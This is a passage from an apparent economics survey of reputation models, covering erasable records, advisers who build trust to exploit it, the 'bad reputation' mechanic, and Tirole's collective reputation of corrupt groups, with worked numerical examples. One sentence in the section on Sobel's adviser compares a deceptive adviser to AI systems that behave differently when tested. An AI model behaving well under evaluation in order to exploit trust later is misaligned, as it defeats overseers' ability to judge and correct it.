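Coarse ratings can have a similar benefit. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) models an agency that sees all the reviews but publishes only one of a few grades. Customers see only the latest grade. After a low grade, they buy the standard product for a while, which gives a normal firm a reason to work hard. They cannot tell from a high grade whether the firm is committed or just in good standing, so their belief that it might be committed never wears away. There is an equilibrium in which a patient firm always expects close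 to its Stackelberg payoff, although other equilibria may be worse.

Customers may also have the whole record but misread it. Jehiel and Samuelson (2012) assume that customers think every firm makes high effort with some fixed frequency, when a normal firm actually adjusts its effort to its record. A patient normal firm can then make high effort just often enough to keep customers buying the customised product, and they never find out what it is doing.

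### Records that a firm can erase

Sellers sometimes bribe dissatisfied customers to delete a bad review, or threaten to sue them. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studied a firm that can erase any period from its record for less than it costs to supply high quality. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything, while a normal firm does whatever is most profitable. Customers see the periods that remain, but not how many are missing.

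Since a normal firm can remove bad periods from its record, a spotless record is no longer strong evidence that a firm is honest. Customers have to judge by the record's length, because an honest firm would have a longer record than a normal firm of the same age.

Suppose a firm gets 1 from selling high quality to a trusting customer and 0 from selling low quality to a distrustful one. High quality costs it 0.5 more than low quality, and erasing a period from its record costs 0.1. In any period, the firm can cheat and erase the evidence, which leaves its record unchanged and makes it 0.4 better off than supplying high quality. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, it will supply high quality only if one more good period on its record raises its future average payoff by at least 0.044. That average cannot exceed 1.5, the payoff from cheating a trusting customer every time, so it can rise by this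 amount at most 33 times. A normal firm will therefore try to build a perfect reputation only if it can do so within about 33 periods.

If honest firms last 10,000 periods on average, only about one in 300 has a record that short. Customers who see a short record will therefore suspect that the firm is normal. For the remaining firms to gain trust quickly enough, some normal firms must give up early, sell low quality openly and earn 0 from then on. A normal firm willing to do this cannot have expected to earn much more than 0 by carrying on.

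Pei shows that this happens in every equilibrium when firms live long enough, even if only a small fraction of them are normal. Normal firms still build reputations, and one with a long enough good record can expect to earn more than 1 per period, but building that record costs nearly as much as the firm gains from it. In the standard theory, a longer expected life helps a firm in the same way as greater patience, but here it hurts because it gives honest firms longer records, which make every new firm look worse by comparison.

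Honest firms might try to help by showing only part of their records, for example half of their good periods. Pei finds that no such policy lets a long-lived normal firm earn more than it would if customers saw no records. If honest firms are too rare for customers to trust a firm they know nothing about, those earnings are still close to 0.

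## When a good record misleads: trust built to be exploited, and good players forced to act badly

The firms in Pei's model make their records less useful by deleting the bad parts, but a complete record can mislead too. A player with bad intentions may behave well for a time so that others trust it when more is at stake, and a well-meaning player may do the wrong thing because the right thing would look suspicious. Most work on these problems is about experts, such as advisers and mechanics, whose clients cannot tell what they need.

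### The friend and the enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a decision maker who depends on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who shares the decision maker's interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Anyone can claim to be a friend, so an adviser can show that she is reliable only through her actions. She therefore benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and the paper also describes when she benefits from exploiting that reputation.

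A simple version, with payoffs chosen for illustration, shows how the enemy's decision depends on the stakes. In each round the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the adviser knows which. She reports a number, and her client then picks an action between 0 and 1. He loses the stake multiplied by the square of the distance between his action and the truth. An adviser who is a friend shares this loss and always tells the truth, while one who is an enemy gains whatever the client loses. The client learns the truth after each round.

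Suppose the client thinks a report is true with probability t. His best action is then t if the report is 1, and 1 − t if it is 0. With a stake of x, an enemy gains xt² by lying and x(1 − t)² by telling the truth, so lying earns her x(2t − 1) more in that round. But lying also exposes her, so the client ignores her from then on and picks 1/2, which gives her only a quarter of each later stake.

Let p be the client's belief that the adviser is a friend, and q the probability that an enemy would lie. The report is true with probability t = 1 − (1 − p)q, and by Bayes' rule a true report raises the belief to p/t. In the last round an enemy has no reputation left to protect. If p is at least 1/2, she lies for certain and gains p² times the stake.

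The table gives the equilibrium of a game with two rounds, in which the client starts with a belief of 60%.

| Next stake, as a multiple of the present one | Chance that an enemy lies now | Client's belief after a true report |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 83% |
| 2 | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | 19% | 65% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

As with the monopolist's price wars, a true report is evidence that the sender is not an enemy only if an enemy might have lied, and an enemy would not lie when much more will be at stake later.

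Now suppose the client needs advice on three small matters, each with a stake of 1, and then on a large one with a stake of 20. An enemy who lies in the first round gains 1, because the client fully trusts the report. She then gets 0.25 in each of the other two small rounds and 5 in the large one, or 6.5 in total. If she tells the truth in all three small rounds, she gains nothing from them, but the client still thinks she is probably a friend when she lies in the last round, and she gains 0.6² × 20 = 7.2. Since this is more than 6.5, she waits until the last round to lie.

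A friend and an enemy would both give three true reports, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. This is pooling, as in the early towns of the entry game. AI systems that behave differently when tested raise the same problem. Someone who counted true reports without looking at the stakes would grow more confident with each one that the adviser was a friend, although the correct probability stays at 60%. If the large matter came first, an enemy would lie about it, so a single true report would prove that the adviser was a friend.

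The client is still right to listen. On the large matter he loses 3.2 if the adviser is a friend and 7.2 if she is an enemy. His average loss is 4.8, compared with 5 without advice, and he also gets three correct answers on the small matters.

*Good Lies* (2019) finds that a decision maker may benefit from some lying. When experts report truthfully, the decision maker learns how able they are but not whether they are biased. Some lying makes present decisions worse but reveals bias, which helps the decision maker choose whom to trust later. This works only if biased experts do most of the lying.

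### Lies that look like mistakes

Sobel's enemy can lie only once, because a false report gives her away. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) instead give the adviser imperfect information, so even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong. An enemy can then lie, pass the lie off as an honest mistake and go on advising.

Suppose an honest adviser's forecasts are right 90% of the time. An enemy has equally good information but half the time reports the opposite of what she believes, so her forecasts are right only half the time. If a client starts out 60% sure that his adviser is honest, a wrong forecast lowers that to 23%, and three right ones in a row then bring it back to 64%.

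An enemy who lies less often is much harder to detect. If she lies one time in ten, her forecasts are right 82% of the time. After twenty forecasts, her typical record would lower the client's belief only from 60% to about 45%.

The observer in this case sees a good record with a few errors, much like an honest expert's. The overall success rate doesn't show whether the errors came at random or when the adviser had most to gain from them. If she lies only about the largest matters, a success rate of 82% is a poor measure of how much her advice has harmed the client.

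### The honest mechanic without customers

In the models above, concern for reputation makes an ill-disposed adviser behave better for a while. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) found a case where the same concern in a well-disposed player destroys everything the player and its customers could have gained from dealing with each other.

A mechanic meets a new motorist in each period. The car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. If the motorist hires him, both get u when he does the right repair and −w when he does the wrong one, where w > u > 0. If the motorist doesn't hire him, both get 0. Later motorists see which repairs he did but not which ones the cars needed.

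If everyone knows that the mechanic has these payoffs, he can do the right repair every time and motorists will hire him. But suppose there is a small chance that he is a bad mechanic who replaces every engine. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, and Mailath and Samuelson explain the result in a version where motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good.

Let u = 1 and w = 2, and suppose motorists initially think the mechanic has a 10% chance of being bad. If they expect a good mechanic to be honest, they will hire him as long as that chance is at most two thirds. A single tune-up proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does one. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. If his first five jobs are all engine replacements, the chance rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%.

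1. After five engines in a row, motorists put the chance of a bad mechanic at 78%, so nobody hires him again.
2. Suppose he has replaced four, and the fifth car also needs an engine. If he replaces it, he gets 1 now and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 now, but he proves that he is good and gets 1 in every later period. The tune-up is better for him if δ is above 3/4, or in general above (u + w)/(2u + w).
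3. A patient mechanic would therefore do a tune-up on the fifth car whatever it needed. This would be wrong half the time and give the motorist −1/2 on average. A bad mechanic would also give the motorist −1/2, so the fifth motorist does not hire him.
4. Four engines are now enough to end his career, so he faces the same choice after three. The reasoning continues back to the first car, and nobody ever hires him.

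Making motorists less suspicious at the start does not solve the problem. If the chance of a bad mechanic is one in a thousand, motorists would stop coming only after an honest mechanic had replaced eleven engines in a row. An honest mechanic would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of starting with such a run, yet that possibility is enough to keep the first motorist away.

Patience hurts the mechanic here, although it guaranteed the firm a high payoff in the product-choice game. If δ were below 3/4, the mechanic would replace the fifth engine and motorists would hire him from the start. Ely and Välimäki also dropped the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Motorists may then hire him occasionally, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

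An observer who saw a mechanic with no customers might conclude that motorists had caught him cheating, when in fact he had never had the chance to cheat anyone. If a few motorists did hire him by mistake and he replaced several engines in a row, it would look like fraud even if every car had needed a new engine. A tune-up would clear his name even if he had wronged the customer by doing it when he knew the car needed a new engine.

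### The adviser who withholds true advice

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found a similar problem with advice. In his example, a social scientist advising a policy maker is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to deal with racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will give less weight to her later advice. She may therefore recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is the wrong policy.

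The model also fits a financial adviser who may have surplus stock to sell. A good adviser wants what is best for the client, while a biased one wants the client to buy as much of the stock as possible. The adviser's information is right only some of the time, and the client later sees how the stock performed.

A biased adviser must recommend buying more often than a good one. If she didn't, the recommendation would not reduce trust in her, and she would make it every time. Advice to buy therefore lowers an adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right.

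Suppose the client thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or biased, and the adviser's information is right 75% of the time. If a good adviser tells the truth and a biased one always recommends buying, the client's belief that the adviser is good starts at 50% and changes as follows.

| Advice | If the stock does well | If the stock does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 43% | 20% |
| Don't buy | 100% | 100% |

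A good adviser with promising news about a stock must choose between helping the client now and protecting her influence over his later decisions. In this example, she tells the truth only if the next decision matters to her less than about twelve times as much as this one. She cares about her reputation only because she wants the client to believe her later and decide well.

Morris shows that if the later decision matters enough, the client learns nothing about the stock or the adviser from the first round of advice. As good advisers say "don't buy" more often, the client learns less from hearing it, and a recommendation to buy looks more suspicious. A biased adviser then has less reason to recommend buying, and in the end both kinds of adviser give the same mix of advice.

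An observer would see a cautious adviser with no sign of bias, but could not tell whether she was good or bad, or whether she had reported what she knew. Checking her advice against events would help little, because "don't buy" improves her reputation even when it is wrong.

In both Sobel's model and Morris's, an adviser's honesty about small matters is therefore a poor guide to the adviser's intentions. In Sobel's model, an enemy tells the truth about small matters to gain trust. In Morris's, a good adviser may lie about them to keep trust, but tells the truth when the present decision is important enough.

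A high reputation can also be a reason for caution. In one of Morris's examples, the good adviser tells the truth and the biased one cares ten times as much about the second decision as about the first. When her information is unfavourable, a biased adviser with a reputation of 50% still recommends buying about 30% of the time. She does so about 75% of the time when her reputation is 95%, because one recommendation can no longer damage it much, and about 80% of the time when it is 5%, because she has little reputation to lose. Bénabou and Laroque's adviser also invests in her reputation mainly when it is neither very high nor very low.

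The problem depends on what the client suspects. If he fears an enemy like Sobel's, who wants him to get everything wrong, a good adviser can tell the truth without looking bad. An earlier draft, Morris (1997), considers a client who fears that the adviser is honest but poorly informed. A good adviser then has a reason to lie only when the news is very surprising. For example, a competent scientist might hold back a startling result until she had built a reputation with more conventional ones.

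Concern for her reputation could keep the adviser honest if her information were always right, or if she could later prove what she had known. Morris adds that a client would generally gain by paying for accurate advice or by committing in advance to how he would use it. His model best fits public debate, where such arrangements are rare.

The client would lose two benefits by ignoring past advice altogether. Concern for reputation makes biased advisers more careful, and past advice helps him recognise them. These benefits can outweigh the drawbacks as long as good advisers still tell the truth.

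### When concern for reputation does harm

*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features of the mechanic's situation that cause the trouble. A very patient player can expect little more than it would get with no customers if the following conditions hold.

- Customers can stay away, and if they do, later customers learn nothing about how the player would have behaved.
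- They take part only if they think good conduct is likely enough.
- Good conduct sometimes produces evidence of a kind that bad conduct produces more often, as when a car really needs a new engine.
- The player can make this evidence less likely, and every other outcome more likely, by behaving in some other way.
- Staying away is the worst thing customers can do to the player.
- Types committed to good conduct are rare enough compared with bad types.

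In their example of a teacher, even good evaluations can arouse suspicion. Students take a class only if they expect good teaching. A good teacher usually gets good evaluations, but a bad teacher can manipulate evaluations so that they are always good. A long run of good evaluations therefore makes students suspect an honest teacher of manipulation. The teacher could dispel that suspicion by teaching badly and getting a poor evaluation. Students foresee this and stay away.

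The last condition limits how far Levine and Fudenberg's payoff guarantee applies. In the mechanic example, a small chance of a committed honest type makes little difference, because a good mechanic still wants to show that he is not bad. With u = 1 and w = 2, if more than a third of mechanics are committed to honesty, motorists will hire at first whatever they expect from the rest. A good mechanic can then give the first car a tune-up, even if that is the wrong repair, and do honest work afterwards. When bad mechanics and committed honest ones are both very rare, the honest ones must outnumber the bad ones by an enormous factor to prevent the harm.

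### What could help

Ely and colleagues let the mechanic publicly give money to the motorist, so he could prove himself by something other than a repair. If the gift is large enough that motorists will hire him whatever repair he does, a good mechanic can use it to show in the first period that he is good. A gift too small to persuade a doubtful motorist has no effect.

Better information helps only if it is the right kind. If customers could see exactly how the player had chosen to behave, that is, what the mechanic would have done with either kind of car, one period of good conduct could separate a good player from a bad one. Reports on whether past repairs worked are not enough, even if they are almost always accurate. A car that runs well with a new engine shows that this repair was right, but a bad mechanic would also have replaced the engine.

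Customers could also punish the player more harshly than by staying away. In one of Ely and colleagues' examples, customers can leave in two ways, one of which hurts the player more. They choose the harsher one if they see signs that the player has changed its behaviour to avoid looking bad. This makes good conduct worthwhile even when it sometimes looks suspicious.

The mechanic's customers also have no reason to take a risk for the benefit of later customers. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. A long relationship may still go wrong in other settings. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell studied an expert who wants to keep a client for as long as possible but can be useful only if highly able. They found that the pressure to protect a reputation can be extremely strong unless both sides settle on very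 inefficient behaviour.

Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, let motorists see only the mechanic's most recent periods, and found no length of record that would be useful to them without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair. If motorists see many periods, the harm remains, partly because one motorist's refusal to hire leads later motorists to refuse as well. If they see only a few, the mechanic has no need to distort his repairs, but the record contains too little information to change their decisions.

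## Collective reputation: how a group's past shapes its members' conduct

A collective reputation is what others expect of a member of a group because of how the group's members have behaved. A motorist who knows little about a particular mechanic, for example, may go by what she has heard about mechanics in general. A collective reputation can give new members trust they have not earned, or make them suffer for what earlier members did.

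Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, gave what he believed to be the first formal account of collective reputation. He argued that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders see individual conduct imperfectly. Outsiders would have no need to consider the group if they saw everything each member had done, and members would have no reason to behave well for the sake of a reputation if outsiders saw nothing.

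Tirole's main example was corruption, which differs greatly between countries and periods. It was common in England two centuries ago, for instance, and is much less common now. He looked for an explanation of these differences in the group's history, and thought it futile to attribute them to culture or race.

### Tirole's model

In each period, every agent meets a new principal, someone who needs a job done. She can offer him a demanding task or a safe one. The demanding task is better for her if the agent is honest, but worse if he cheats. Suppose the demanding task gives her 4 if he is honest and 0 if he cheats, while the safe task gives her 3 if he is honest and 2 if he cheats. She should offer the demanding task only if she thinks he is at least 2/3 likely to be honest.

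In this model, honest agents never cheat, dishonest agents always cheat, and opportunists, the normal type, weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of future trust. An opportunist gets B from the demanding task and b from the safe one, plus an extra G if he cheats on either. Newcomers replace the agents who leave, and the mix of types stays constant.

If an agent has ever cheated, each new principal finds out with probability x. Otherwise, his record looks clean to her. She doesn't know his age, so she can't tell a newcomer from someone who has had many chances to cheat.

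The following numbers are for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | share of honest agents | 0.35 |
| β | share of dishonest agents | 0.15 |
| γ | share of opportunists | 0.5 |
| λ | chance that an agent stays for another period | 0.95 |
| x | chance that a principal learns of past cheating | 0.5 |
| δ | discount factor, including the chance of staying | 0.855 |
| B − b | value to an agent of being trusted for one period | 4 |
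| G | gain from cheating once | 1.5 |

### How the same group can be honest or corrupt

Suppose first that all opportunists are honest. A dishonest agent can still look clean, because he has only just arrived or because the principal failed to discover his past. The share of dishonest agents who look clean is

Y = (1 − λ) + λ(1 − x) = 1 − λx,

or 0.525 in the example. The probability that an agent with a clean-looking record will be honest is therefore

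(α + γ) / (α + γ + βY) = 0.85/0.929,

or about 92%. This is well above 2/3, so principals trust agents whose records look clean.

An opportunist who cheats once has no reason to stop, because further cheating makes discovery no more likely. He therefore compares never cheating with always cheating. Always cheating earns him G in every period, starting now. It costs him x(B − b) per period on average, starting with the next one, when principals can first learn what he did. He stays honest if

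G < xδ(B − b).

The right-hand side is 1.71 and G is 1.5, so honesty is worthwhile. This is an equilibrium in which only dishonest agents cheat.

Now suppose that all opportunists cheat. An agent with a clean-looking record will be honest with probability

α / (α + (β + γ)Y) = 0.35/0.691,

or about 51%. Principals therefore offer everyone the safe task. A clean record gains an opportunist nothing, so he cheats, and the principals were right not to trust him. This too is an equilibrium, with the same people, payoffs and information.

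The two equilibria can coexist only if records are neither too poor nor too good. In the example, the honest equilibrium requires x to be above 0.44, since opportunists would otherwise cheat even if principals trusted them. The corrupt equilibrium requires x to be below 0.77. Above that, principals would catch so many cheats that they would trust anyone with a clean-looking record even if every opportunist cheated, which would give opportunists a reason to keep their records clean.

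In Tirole's full model, each new offence raises the chance of discovery, but by less than the one before. An agent who has cheated often therefore has less to lose by cheating again, and after enough offences he never stops.

### One bad period

Suppose the group starts in the honest equilibrium. In period 0, the gain from cheating is so large that every opportunist cheats. From period 1 on, conditions are the same as before period 0.

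The opportunists who cheated in period 0 will keep cheating, since they already have a past to hide. But 5% of them leave each period, and their replacements have done nothing wrong, so one might expect the group to recover over time.

To test this, Tirole made the assumption most favourable to trust, which is that every opportunist who arrives after period 0 is honest. The chance that an agent with a clean-looking record will be honest in period t is then

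p(t) = (α + γ(1 − λᵗ)) / (α + γ(1 − λᵗ) + βY + γ(1 − x)λᵗ).

The term γ(1 − λᵗ) counts the honest newcomers who have replaced culprits, and γ(1 − x)λᵗ counts the remaining culprits whose past the principal fails to discover.

| Period | Chance that an agent with a clean-looking record will be honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 7 | 66.4% |
| 8 | 67.9% |

Even on this assumption, principals will not trust anyone until period 8, when about a third of the culprits have left. An opportunist who arrives in period 1 therefore faces seven periods of suspicion, however he behaves. If he cheats in all of them, he gains

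G(1 + δ + … + δ⁶) = 6.89

in today's terms. The most that a clean record could be worth to him from period 8 onward is

xδ⁷(B − b)/(1 − δ) = 4.61.

So he cheats.

This newcomer now has a record of cheating too. An opportunist who arrives in period 2 finds, as his predecessor did, that all the older opportunists have cheated and that he faces at least seven periods of suspicion. He cheats for the same reason, and so does every opportunist after him. The chance that a member with a clean-looking record is honest falls to 51% in period 1 and stays there permanently. After a hundred periods, fewer than 1% of the original culprits remain, but the group is just as corrupt.

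Everyone in this model is acting rationally, and a newcomer could not restore trust by behaving well. Even if everyone who arrived in a given period agreed to be honest, they would be too few to change what principals expect.

The result depends on principals not knowing who is new. If they could recognise the agents who arrived after period 0, they could trust them straight away, because at least 85% of those agents would be honest if they expected to be trusted. Tirole meant the assumption about age to stand for the more general difficulty of knowing how many chances someone has had to cheat.

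### Why a short crackdown fails

Suppose the government runs an anti-corruption campaign that stops every opportunist from cheating in period 1. Newcomers who arrive during the campaign finish it with clean records. But the older opportunists have cheated before and will cheat again as soon as it ends. Trust cannot return before period 8, so an opportunist with a clean record faces six more periods of suspicion. Cheating during those periods is worth 6.30 to him, while keeping his record clean is worth at most 5.39. So he starts cheating in period 2, and the campaign has no lasting effect.

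Tirole's comparison counts only what an agent gains by cheating before trust returns. That is enough to show that a one-period campaign fails, but an agent who keeps cheating would also gain G in every period after that. If we include those gains, always cheating is worth G/(1 − δ), or 10.3, and longer campaigns fail as well.

| Length of crackdown | Periods of suspicion still to come | Gain from always cheating afterwards | Most a clean record could be worth |
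|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 period | 6 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| 3 periods | 4 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 periods | 2 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 6 periods | 1 | 10.3 | 11.8 |

In this example, the crackdown has to last six periods before agents with clean records have any reason to keep them clean. Even then, corruption will resume if everyone expects it to.

One period of temptation was therefore enough to make the group corrupt, but one period of enforced honesty could not make it honest again. The abstract of Tirole's earlier version, *Persistence of Corruption*, gave this as part of the reason corruption "tends to ratchet up but not down". In 1993 he wrote more cautiously that he had "but an example" of this asymmetry, with no general result that corruption rises faster than it falls. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), the published version, gives necessary and sufficient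 conditions for a group to rebuild its reputation.

### Officials who want to look corrupt

In the model above, opportunists want to seem honest. Tirole also applied his approach to extortion, where an official benefits from seeming corrupt. A firm needs a permit and decides whether to offer a bribe. Honest officials always issue the permit, and corrupt ones do so only for a bribe. Without a bribe, an opportunist would still slightly prefer issuing the permit to refusing it, perhaps because of his conscience or the risk of punishment. But if he issues it, later firms may hear of it and offer him nothing.

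With the same numbers as before, suppose a firm knows of no case in which the official worked without a bribe. The firm puts the chance of a refusal at 25% if opportunists always give in, and at least 65% if they hold out for a bribe. When a bribe costs half the permit's value, the firm will pay only in a country where opportunists hold out. Both situations can be equilibria if refusing once costs an opportunist less than about three bribes.

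The official is in much the same position as the weak monopolist in the chain-store game, who also accepted a loss to look tough. The difference between the trust and extortion models matters for policy because better information about officials' past conduct affects them differently. A good enough record of past conduct rules out the corrupt equilibrium in the trust model, but in the extortion model the equilibrium without extortion disappears when firms are too well informed, because an official with no known act of weakness is then very likely to be corrupt.

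### Conventions, norms and discrimination

Other theories also explain why a group's behaviour persists, and Tirole took care to separate his own from three of them.

A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several equilibria that people happen to have settled on. A country could change sides overnight if everyone expected everyone else to. Expectations matter in Tirole's model too, since the honest and corrupt equilibria can both exist. But the bad period removes the honest equilibrium, so a change of expectations is no longer enough. Even if everyone expected newcomers to be honest, principals would be right to distrust clean-looking records until period 8, and newcomers would therefore cheat.

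Mauro (2004), in *The Persistence of Corruption and Slow Economic Growth*, explains the persistence of corruption as something closer to a convention. When corruption is widespread, individuals have no incentive to fight it, even if they would all be better off without it. His models have several equilibria, and a country can be stuck in a bad one even without a bad past record.

Norms, in the sociological sense that Tirole uses, work through approval. Someone may refuse to drop litter in an empty park, against her narrow interest, because she would think less of herself if she did. Tirole's opportunists have no such feelings, and the share of honest people is the same before and after the bad period. In *On the Cultural Transmission of Corruption* (Hauk and Sáez-Martí, 2001), by contrast, values can change, because parents decide how much effort to put into passing them on. This model also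 has two steady states with different levels of corruption. More recently, *Why Institutions Endure* (Majeed, 2025) links lasting corruption to a population's norms and its leadership.

These accounts differ on how an official would behave after moving to another country. If corruption comes from values, an official brought up in an honest country might stay honest in a corrupt one, at least for a while. In Tirole's model, opportunists would adapt at once because they respond only to incentives.

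Statistical discrimination is the idea closest to collective reputation. In Kenneth Arrow's 1973 theory, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and employers then see an imperfect test of it. If employers expect few members of a group to have the skill, they give little weight to a good test result. Members of the group then gain little by acquiring the skill, so few of them do, and the employers' expectation proves correct. Tirole's corrupt equilibrium is self-fulfilling in the same way. But Arrow's model covers a single decision and does not include what earlier members of the group did. Its result would be the same with only one employer and one worker.

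MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Required Reading #6* (2008) asks students to compare what the theories predict after particular events, including a one-period rise in the benefits of corruption and an amnesty for past offences. If a group were corrupt because its members shared some fixed trait, neither event would have a lasting effect. Arrow's model is static, so it contains no past offences for an amnesty to forgive. In Tirole's model, one period of high temptation can corrupt the group permanently, and an amnesty might reverse this.

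If an amnesty wipes all records, principals cannot learn of earlier offences, and older opportunists have as much reason to be honest as newcomers in a trusting society. Recovery still depends on what people expect. If they expect opportunists to be honest, 85% of agents will be, and principals can trust them immediately. The amnesty then restores trust in one period, while a crackdown takes six.

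An amnesty works only if people think it will not happen again. An opportunist who expects another one has less to lose by cheating in the meantime. With the numbers above, if he thought there was more than about a 12% chance of an amnesty before each new period, he would cheat even in a society that trusted him.

### When conditions keep changing

Tirole studied a group whose environment is constant except for one shock. Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, thought this captured the persistence of reputations "at least partially". But as long as several equilibria exist, a change in expectations might still suddenly shift behaviour. Levin let the cost of effort vary randomly over time and found conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, so the group's history and present circumstances together determine what its members do.

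In his version, some workers are productive and can choose whether to make an effort, while the rest never make one. Each worker has a good or a bad record, which depends partly on luck, and employers pay more when they expect more effort. Unlike an agent in Tirole's model, a worker with a bad record can regain a good one.

The value of a good record depends on how other members of the group have behaved. Suppose half the workers are productive, and 30% of the unproductive ones have good records through luck. If 90% of productive workers have good records, an employer puts the chance that a worker is productive at 75% after seeing a good record and 12.5% after seeing a bad one. If only 40% of productive workers have good records, those chances are 57% and 46%, so the record makes little difference and workers have less reason to protect it. Levin gives the example of malpractice suits, which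 can ruin a doctor's career if patients think that only careless doctors are sued. Doctors have less reason to fear a suit if patients think suits are common and reveal little about a doctor.

In equilibrium, workers make an effort when its cost is below a certain level, and that level is higher for a group with a good reputation. Members of such a group can therefore keep making an effort when conditions worsen. If a group has a poor reputation, a small improvement in conditions may not change its members' behaviour, and the cost of effort may have to fall a long way before they respond. Levin found the same pattern when he turned Arrow's theory into a model with successive generations of workers. A modest programme to make training cheaper might then have no effect on a group that employers have learned to expect little from, while a much larger one could succeed.

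His uniqueness result rests on its own assumptions. For example, workers must put in more effort when conditions and their group's reputation improve, and the cost of effort must sometimes be so high or so low that expectations don't matter.

### One bit of memory between generations

A group can also sustain good behaviour with very little information about its members. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who live for two periods, dealing with an old partner when young and a young partner when old. If a young person exploits a partner who cooperates, their next partner sees a mark against them, and nobody sees anything else.

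Some people are honest and cooperate with anyone whose record is clear. The rest are strategic and differ in how much they would lose if a partner exploited them. They may cooperate when young so that the next generation will cooperate with them, but they always defect when old because they have no future to protect.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each person a payoff of 1, exploiting a cooperative partner gives a payoff of 3, and 60% of people are honest. There are then two stable outcomes. Either every strategic young person cooperates with a partner whose record is clear, or none does. If strategic young people expect more than about 24% of others like them to cooperate, they move toward full cooperation. If they expect fewer, cooperation among them disappears.

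A larger share of honest people makes the good outcome easier to reach. The tipping point is about 45% when 55% of people are honest, and only 6% when 65% are. Li and Lukyanov warn that this is easy to misread, because cooperation measured at the tipping point falls as honesty increases. But the tipping point is unstable, so a society would not stay there.

They also considered the case where marks sometimes disappear before the next partner can see them. In this example, if more than one mark in nine disappears, the only equilibrium left is the one in which no strategic person cooperates. People know about this forgiveness when they decide whether to cheat, so it does harm that a single unexpected amnesty need not do in Tirole's model.

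In Li and Lukyanov's model, which stable outcome a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another. In that respect their result is closer to a convention than Tirole's is. An old offence cannot cast suspicion on later generations, because each mark lasts for one meeting and disappears with the person who carried it.

### Other reasons for persistence, and some evidence

Other theories also predict lasting corruption, so it is not in itself good evidence for Tirole's theory. Tirole himself listed further causes. Corrupt officials may prefer corrupt subordinates, who will share their bribes, and corrupt colleagues, who can't safely report them. They may also want corrupt successors, who won't make them look bad. If so, an anti-corruption campaign should target senior officials, since honest officials can't easily rise while corrupt ones control promotions. A poor government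 may also be unable to pay its officials enough to keep them honest, and then lose so much revenue to corruption that it stays poor.

To test the theory directly, researchers would need to follow a group after the people who damaged its reputation had left, and check whether newcomers behaved worse than similar people in a group without that history. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested the more basic question of whether people will protect a group's reputation at all. A member who doesn't cheat alone gives up the gain from cheating, while the whole group shares the benefit.

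*Group reputations: An experimental foray* compared markets in which sellers could build individual reputations, group reputations or none. Only small groups of sellers built reputations and avoided a collapse of trade. *Sustaining Group Reputation* points to two advantages groups have over individuals. Their members can tell one another who has cheated, and they can punish the cheats themselves. The corrupt officials in Tirole's model had neither advantage, but he also modelled firms, which can dismiss workers who damage their reputation.

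## Firms and industries that share one name

A car buyer doesn't know who welded the body, so she can't hold a careless welder's past work against him. She judges the car by the manufacturer's name and leaves the manufacturer to deal with the welder. In Tirole's model of such a firm, customers respond to the firm's average quality, and the firm responds to what it learns about each worker.

### Why a worker protects the firm's name

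The firm is a cooperative whose workers share its revenue equally. Each worker makes one item of high or low quality per period. Customers know the average quality of past periods and pay what they expect an item to be worth. As in the corruption model, workers are honest, dishonest or opportunistic. An opportunist must put in effort worth G to make a high-quality item.

If a worker has ever made a bad item, the firm discovers this with probability x in each later period and then dismisses him. A replacement costs nothing to hire and may be honest, while a worker who has made one bad item will go on making them.

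An opportunist weighs the effort against the income he would lose by dismissal. He works hard if

G < pxδ / (1 − δ(1 − x)),

where p is the price of an item and therefore each worker's income, and δ again includes the chance of staying in the group.

Suppose a good item is worth 10 to customers and a bad one 2, effort costs 3, and x is 10%. The mix of types and the discount factor are the same as in the corruption example.

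| | Firm with a good name | Firm with a poor name |
|---|---|---|
| What opportunists do | work hard | cut corners |
| Share of items that are good | 94% | 61% |
| Income per worker | 9.54 | 6.88 |
| Highest cost of effort at which an opportunist works hard | 3.54 | 2.55 |

Working hard lowers an opportunist's payoff by 3, so opportunists work hard only in the firm with the good name. Both firms supervise their workers equally well, but the threat of dismissal is weaker in the firm with the poor name because a job there is worth less. That firm still dismisses about seven times as many people, because more of its workers make bad items.

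Better supervision can make up for this. If x were 13%, opportunists would work hard even for the lower income, so the firm could not get stuck with a poor reputation. If x were below about 8%, they would cut corners even in a firm with a good reputation.

Cabral (2016), in *Living Up to Expectations*, finds a similar pattern when he treats a firm as a single decision maker. He assumes that customers punish quality that falls short of their expectations more than they reward quality that exceeds them. A firm with a good name then has more to lose and invests more in quality, while one with a poor name has little reason to invest.

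A period of lax management can trap Tirole's firm just as one bad period trapped his corrupt officials. He concludes that the firm can escape only by dismissing its whole workforce, including the honest workers, if it can afford to.

### Growers who cannot dismiss one another

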